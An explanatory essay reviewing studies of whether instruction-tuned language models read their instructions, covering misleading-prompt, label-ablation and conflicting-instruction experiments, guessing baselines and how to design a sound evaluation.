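A model can do well on an unseen task without using the instruction. Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "The museum opened in 1910" and "The museum is over a century old", followed by the options "yes" and "no". Most readers would guess, without reading the instruction, that the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. Even someone who had no idea of the task would be right about half the time by picking an option at random.

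Researchers test what the instruction contributes by changing it and leaving the rest of the prompt the same. They may delete it, replace it with something irrelevant or misleading, or reduce it to a list of permitted answers. They may also ask for something that conflicts with the usual task, so a model that ignores the instruction gives a recognisable wrong answer.

### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

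Webson and Pavlick (2021) ran the best-known early test in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* They wrote more than 30 templates for entailment, a task type T0 was not trained on. Some templates asked the right question, such as "Are we justified in saying that...?" Others asked a different question, such as whether the text was sports news, or put an unrelated remark about soup stock between the two sentences.

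Without further training, the three-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. T0++, a version tuned on more datasets, was the only model that did significantly better with proper instructions than with every other kind. It still got 78% of the RTE entailment questions right when prompted with "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the test sentences are grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

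Webson and Pavlick also trained models on 4 to 256 entailment examples, using one template per run, and found that irrelevant templates worked as well as proper ones. This is less surprising than the zero-shot result, because a model can learn the task without reading a template that never changes. The choice of answer words mattered much more. After 32 examples, ALBERT, a small model, was 22.2 points more accurate when "yes" meant entailment than when "no" did.

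These tests assume that people would do badly with such prompts. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, checked this with participants recruited online, who each answered one test question before any others. When the instruction was a complaint about Middle English, people gave the correct entailment answer 79% of the time and T0++ 83%. People also do the obvious task when the instruction is useless, so a model's success with irrelevant prompts is not evidence of a defect.

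People and models did respond differently to misleading instructions. The researchers chose sentence pairs for which judging word overlap and judging entailment give opposite answers. In one pair, the first passage says that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the second sentence calls a female rabbit a buck. A reader asked whether the two share many words should say "yes", but a model that judges entailment will say "no", because the second does not follow from the first.

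People mostly did the task they were instructed to do. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to judge entailment anyway, and GPT-3.5 did so less. GPT-4 behaved most like people, but its results varied a lot between instructions. For example, when the prompt asked whether one sentence paraphrased the other, GPT-4 gave the entailment answer every time. Each misleading instruction was tested on only five sentence pairs, so the results for single instructions are rough.

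### The label-guessing baseline

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed the instructions during training as well. They tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on unseen tasks. For comparison, they calculated the score of a baseline that picks at random from the correct set of labels. This baseline gets 1/*K* of the answers right on a task with *K* equally likely choices, and averages 42.6% on the test's classification tasks.

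The table gives percentages for those tasks. In the last column, the model could write only permitted labels.

| Model | Valid labels | Correct | Correct when restricted to valid labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 before tuning | 27 | 12.8 | Not reported |
| T5, 1 training example per task | 97 | 43 | Not reported |
| T5, 10 training examples per task | 96.2 | 44.3 | 47.1 |
| T0 | 64.6 | 34.0 | 51.3 |
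| Random guessing | 100 | 42.6 | 42.6 |

Tuning on one example per task raised the score by 30 points, which looks like a large gain in zero-shot ability. But a score of this kind has two parts:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{valid label}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{valid label})$$

Dividing the second column by the first gives the accuracy among answers with a valid label, which was about 47% before tuning and 44% after. This estimate is rough, since the untuned model may have produced valid labels mainly on easier tasks, but the whole gain from tuning could have come from learning the output format.

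The same problem can reverse a ranking. T0 scored below the guessing baseline when it wrote its answers freely, but above both the baseline and the tuned T5 when it could write only valid labels. A benchmark that reported only the free-form score would not have shown that T0 was more accurate but worse at formatting its answers.

A classification score means little without the score that random guessing would get. With 200 examples per task, the tuned T5 scored 52%, which is 39 points above the untuned model but 9.4 points above random guessing, at 42.6%. A model that matches the guessing score may not be guessing, because it could do well on some tasks and worse than chance on others. A model can also beat random guessing by always giving the same answer. If 70% of the correct answers are "no", a model that always answers "no" scores 70%.

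### Which parts of a definition matter

Kung and Peng also trained models on simplified definitions, which kept only the list of labels for classification tasks and nothing for writing tasks. These models did almost as well as those trained on full definitions. However, every prompt in this experiment contained two worked examples, which could reveal the task without the definition. The definition added little to the examples, but the experiment did not test how much it would add in a zero-shot prompt.

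Another experiment used the full definitions but put a wrong worked example in each training prompt. This made almost no difference to the scores with up to 50 training examples per task, and a slight difference with 200. Wrong examples in the test prompts did lower the scores, so the models had not simply learned to ignore examples.

Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, removed different parts of the definitions in the same collection and retrained the models each time. Their prompts contained two worked examples too. These are the scores on unseen classification tasks, measured by overlap with the correct answer:

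| Definition in training and test | T5, 770 million parameters | T5, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| Task category, domain, reasoning type and labels only | 59.3 | 73.4 |
| Full text with the words shuffled | 57.2 | 64.1 |
| Without the meanings of the labels | 57.4 | 61.3 |
| Without any information about labels | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| No definition | 53.5 | 55.6 |
| Random label, no model | 53.4 | 53.4 |

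The definitions helped mainly by providing information about the labels. Leaving out the labels' meanings lowered the larger model's score by 9.5 points and the smaller model's by only 2.8, so the larger model used more than the list of permitted words. Kung and Peng used a model of the smaller size, which may be why a bare list of labels was nearly enough in their experiment.

The results also depend on whether the labels are new. When a task's labels had appeared in training, removing the list of labels made no difference on average, but removing the explanation of what they meant lowered performance by 13.2 points. For unseen labels, removing the list lowered performance by 15.9 points and removing the explanation lowered it by 6.1. The 13.2-point drop makes sense if "yes" and "no" mean different things in different training tasks, since the model then needs the explanation to determine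 which meaning applies. The models used their instructions selectively, which is more use than Kung and Peng's results alone suggest.

### Conflicting instructions and model size

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, from July 2026, applies the conflict design to newer models. It compares five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models on three familiar tasks. For each input, one prompt asks for the usual answer and another asks for a changed one: an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite sentiment, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem.

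If *y* is the usual answer, the failure rate is

$$P(\hat{y}_{\text{changed}} = y \mid \hat{y}_{\text{usual}} = y),$$

the proportion of questions for which the model still gives the usual answer when told to change it, counting only questions that it can answer under the usual instruction. The table gives this rate in per cent for five of the nine datasets, averaged over three wordings.

| Model size (parameters) | School reading questions | Science questions | Film reviews | Financial news | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
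|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 79.8 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 92.1 | 84.1 | 94.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 20.1 | 49.9 | 57.3 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 17.7 |

The smallest model classified 93% of the financial sentences correctly, then repeated nearly all of those answers when asked for the opposite. On an ordinary test, it would have scored almost as high as the 27-billion-parameter model, which could follow both instructions. Larger models mostly failed less often, but the 9-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one on two of the sentiment datasets, and the largest model did worse than the 9-billion one on MultiArith.

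Wording explains some of this unevenness. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 57 across the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points. That is possible only if one wording worked nearly every time and another mostly failed, so a test with a single wording could have made the model look either excellent or very poor.

A model can have a low failure rate without following the instruction. In the arithmetic task, only the original answer counts as a failure, so a wrong answer passes even if it is not twice the original. The 2-billion-parameter model's rate of 21.5% may therefore be low partly because it made many plain mistakes. In the multiple-choice task, a model that picked at random would return the correct option 25% of the time, so the 9-billion-parameter model's 25.1% on reading questions is no better than chance.

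### New labels for the same options

In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave MMLU questions to 20 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They kept the content of each question the same and changed only the option labels, which were A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV. They instructed each model to respond with only the letter, number or Roman numeral, and counted an answer only if it matched the correct label exactly.

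| Labels | Correct (%) | Change without the instruction (points) | Correct with the option texts removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 42.2 | −5.7 | 13.9 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 63.1 | −1.9 | 23.3 |
| I, II, III, IV | 32.6 | −10.8 | 13.0 |

The first column averages all 20 models, and the other two leave out the three largest. The drop for letters without the instruction was not statistically significant.

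Much of the 30-point gap between numbers and Roman numerals comes from the exact-match rule. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options, 98.8% of answers had a valid label when the options were numbered, compared with 51.2% for letters and 44.1% for Roman numerals. Many models wrote ordinary numbers regardless of the instruction. The gap cannot reflect knowledge of the subjects, which the labels do not affect. It also does not look like a habit learned from the benchmark, since MMLU questions normally have lettered options and models scored much lower with letters than with numbers.

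Llama-3.1-70B is a clear case, although Lim and Lim tested it on only 5% of the questions. On MMLU-Pro with lettered options, it got 25.3% right, but only 32.2% of its answers had a valid label. Nearly four in five of those valid answers were correct, so the model failed far more often by giving an invalid label than by choosing a wrong option. With numbered options, every answer was valid and 53.1% were correct.

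The results from removing the option texts are harder to interpret. A model could still follow the instruction by naming any label, which would give 25% accuracy on average, and most models scored well below that with letters or Roman numerals. But a model that pointed out that the options were blank would also be marked wrong, and many users would prefer that response. The models also ran at reduced numerical precision (4-bit), and at least one published result is inconsistent. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 is listed with 30% accuracy with letters on MMLU-Pro, yet the share of its answers with a valid label is given as 0.00%. The study is better evidence that models break format instructions than that they cannot understand them.

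### Understanding an instruction and giving it priority

The main objection to conflict tests is that a model may understand the instruction but give more weight to another cue. For instance, a request for a wrong answer conflicts with most of what developers train models to do. In *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a set of 1,012 questions that go against such training, the chat model DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 72% when asked to write code without comments and 0% when asked for deliberately incorrect answers. It seems unlikely that the model could understand the first request but never the second.

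Robot policies offer more direct evidence. *DeRail* (2026) reports that the policy π0.5 sometimes continues the task suggested by the scene after the instruction changes. Differences between the instructions persisted throughout the language part of the network but became much weaker in the part that produces movements. Similarly, Lin and colleagues' tuned puzzle models used new move names early in training but later stopped. These models seem to have lost the tendency to act on the rule before they lost the ability to read it.

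Some failures may come from having to work out the true sentiment and then reverse it, which the Qwen3.5 models had to do without writing out their reasoning. On *Inverse IFEval*, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering scored 54.2%, while the version that does not scored 40.3%. Both could read the same words, so being unable to read the instruction is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

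Larger models' success on conflict tests may likewise come partly from a stronger tendency to obey anything that looks like an instruction. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a task, such as translation, and a text containing stray notes like "Output as JSON", which the models were supposed to treat as part of the text. When Qwen3 models did not write out their reasoning, the share of cases they handled correctly fell from 66% at 0.6 billion parameters to 38% at 235 billion. Larger models seem to be more responsive to instructions without being correspondingly better at judging which ones to follow.

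The objection is weaker when the instruction is ordinary. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (2025) describes tests in which models had to translate, proofread or rewrite a text that was itself a question. They succeeded only 5% of the time, and most failures came from answering the question instead. Users do ask for questions to be translated, and a model that understands such a request but doesn't act on it is no more useful to them than one that misunderstands it. These tests measure whether the instruction controls the output, which zero-shot generalisation requires, but they are a poor guide to why it fails to.

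### Benchmark tuning and chat tuning

The kind of tuning data matters too. In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) told models to use reversed labels, such as "negative" for a positive review, in nine classification datasets. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which were tuned mainly on research benchmarks, scored well below the 50% or so expected from guessing, so they were systematically giving the usual labels. Vicuna, which was tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI's GPT models improved with size, but GPT-4 was still 15.7 points worse with reversed labels than with normal ones.

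Kung and Peng found a similar difference with Alpaca, a model tuned on varied general requests. On unseen writing tasks, its score fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when they removed the definition from the test prompt but kept one worked example, so Alpaca was evidently using the definitions. After further tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions, versions trained and tested with definitions differed by only 3 points from versions trained and tested without them, but the latter could adapt to the missing definitions during that tuning.

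Results for T0 and Flan-T5 should be checked before they are applied to chat models. The reason for the difference is less certain. The models also differ in size, pretraining and later training, and Flan-T5 had trained on entailment, one of the tasks whose labels Li and colleagues reversed, so its training had more strongly reinforced the original labels.

### What a sound test needs

A sound test of zero-shot generalisation would use the same inputs with different instructions that a user might plausibly give. Suppose a researcher collects news articles and asks a model two questions about each: "Is this article about sport?" and "Does this article quote anyone?" She keeps only articles for which the correct answers differ, half with "yes" to the first question and half with "yes" to the second. The model gets credit for an article only if it answers both questions correctly.

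A model that gives the same answer to both questions scores zero. One that guesses at random scores 25%, and one that reads the question but not the article can score 50% by always answering "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. To score higher, a model must use both the question and the article. Neither question requires a wrong or absurd answer, so the objection about priorities is weaker here. If the model had been tuned on topic classification, the second question would also show whether it kept applying the trained task.

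Every classification score should appear next to guessing baselines, including one that always gives the most common label. A stronger check is to train a model on the inputs and answers without the instructions. If that model can match a tuned model's benchmark score, the score is not evidence that the tuned model reads its instructions.

Format and content need separate scores. For classification, researchers can report how often the model's freely written answers have a valid label, and how accurate it is when it must choose among the valid labels. When the instruction changes the answer, researchers can also sort errors by cause. In *KCIF*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and alter the result, for example by printing it in capitals or adding one to a number. They counted a right answer left unaltered as an instruction error and a wrong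 answer correctly altered as a knowledge error. A program could sort about 80% of the errors this way.

In tests by Murthy and colleagues, GPT-4o lost 36% of its accuracy when it had to alter its answers, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 90%. Some of this loss reflects the difficulty of alterations such as spelling the answer backwards, rather than a failure to follow instructions. Separating misreading the instruction from being unable to carry it out would require a further control, in which the model is given the correct answer and only has to alter it.
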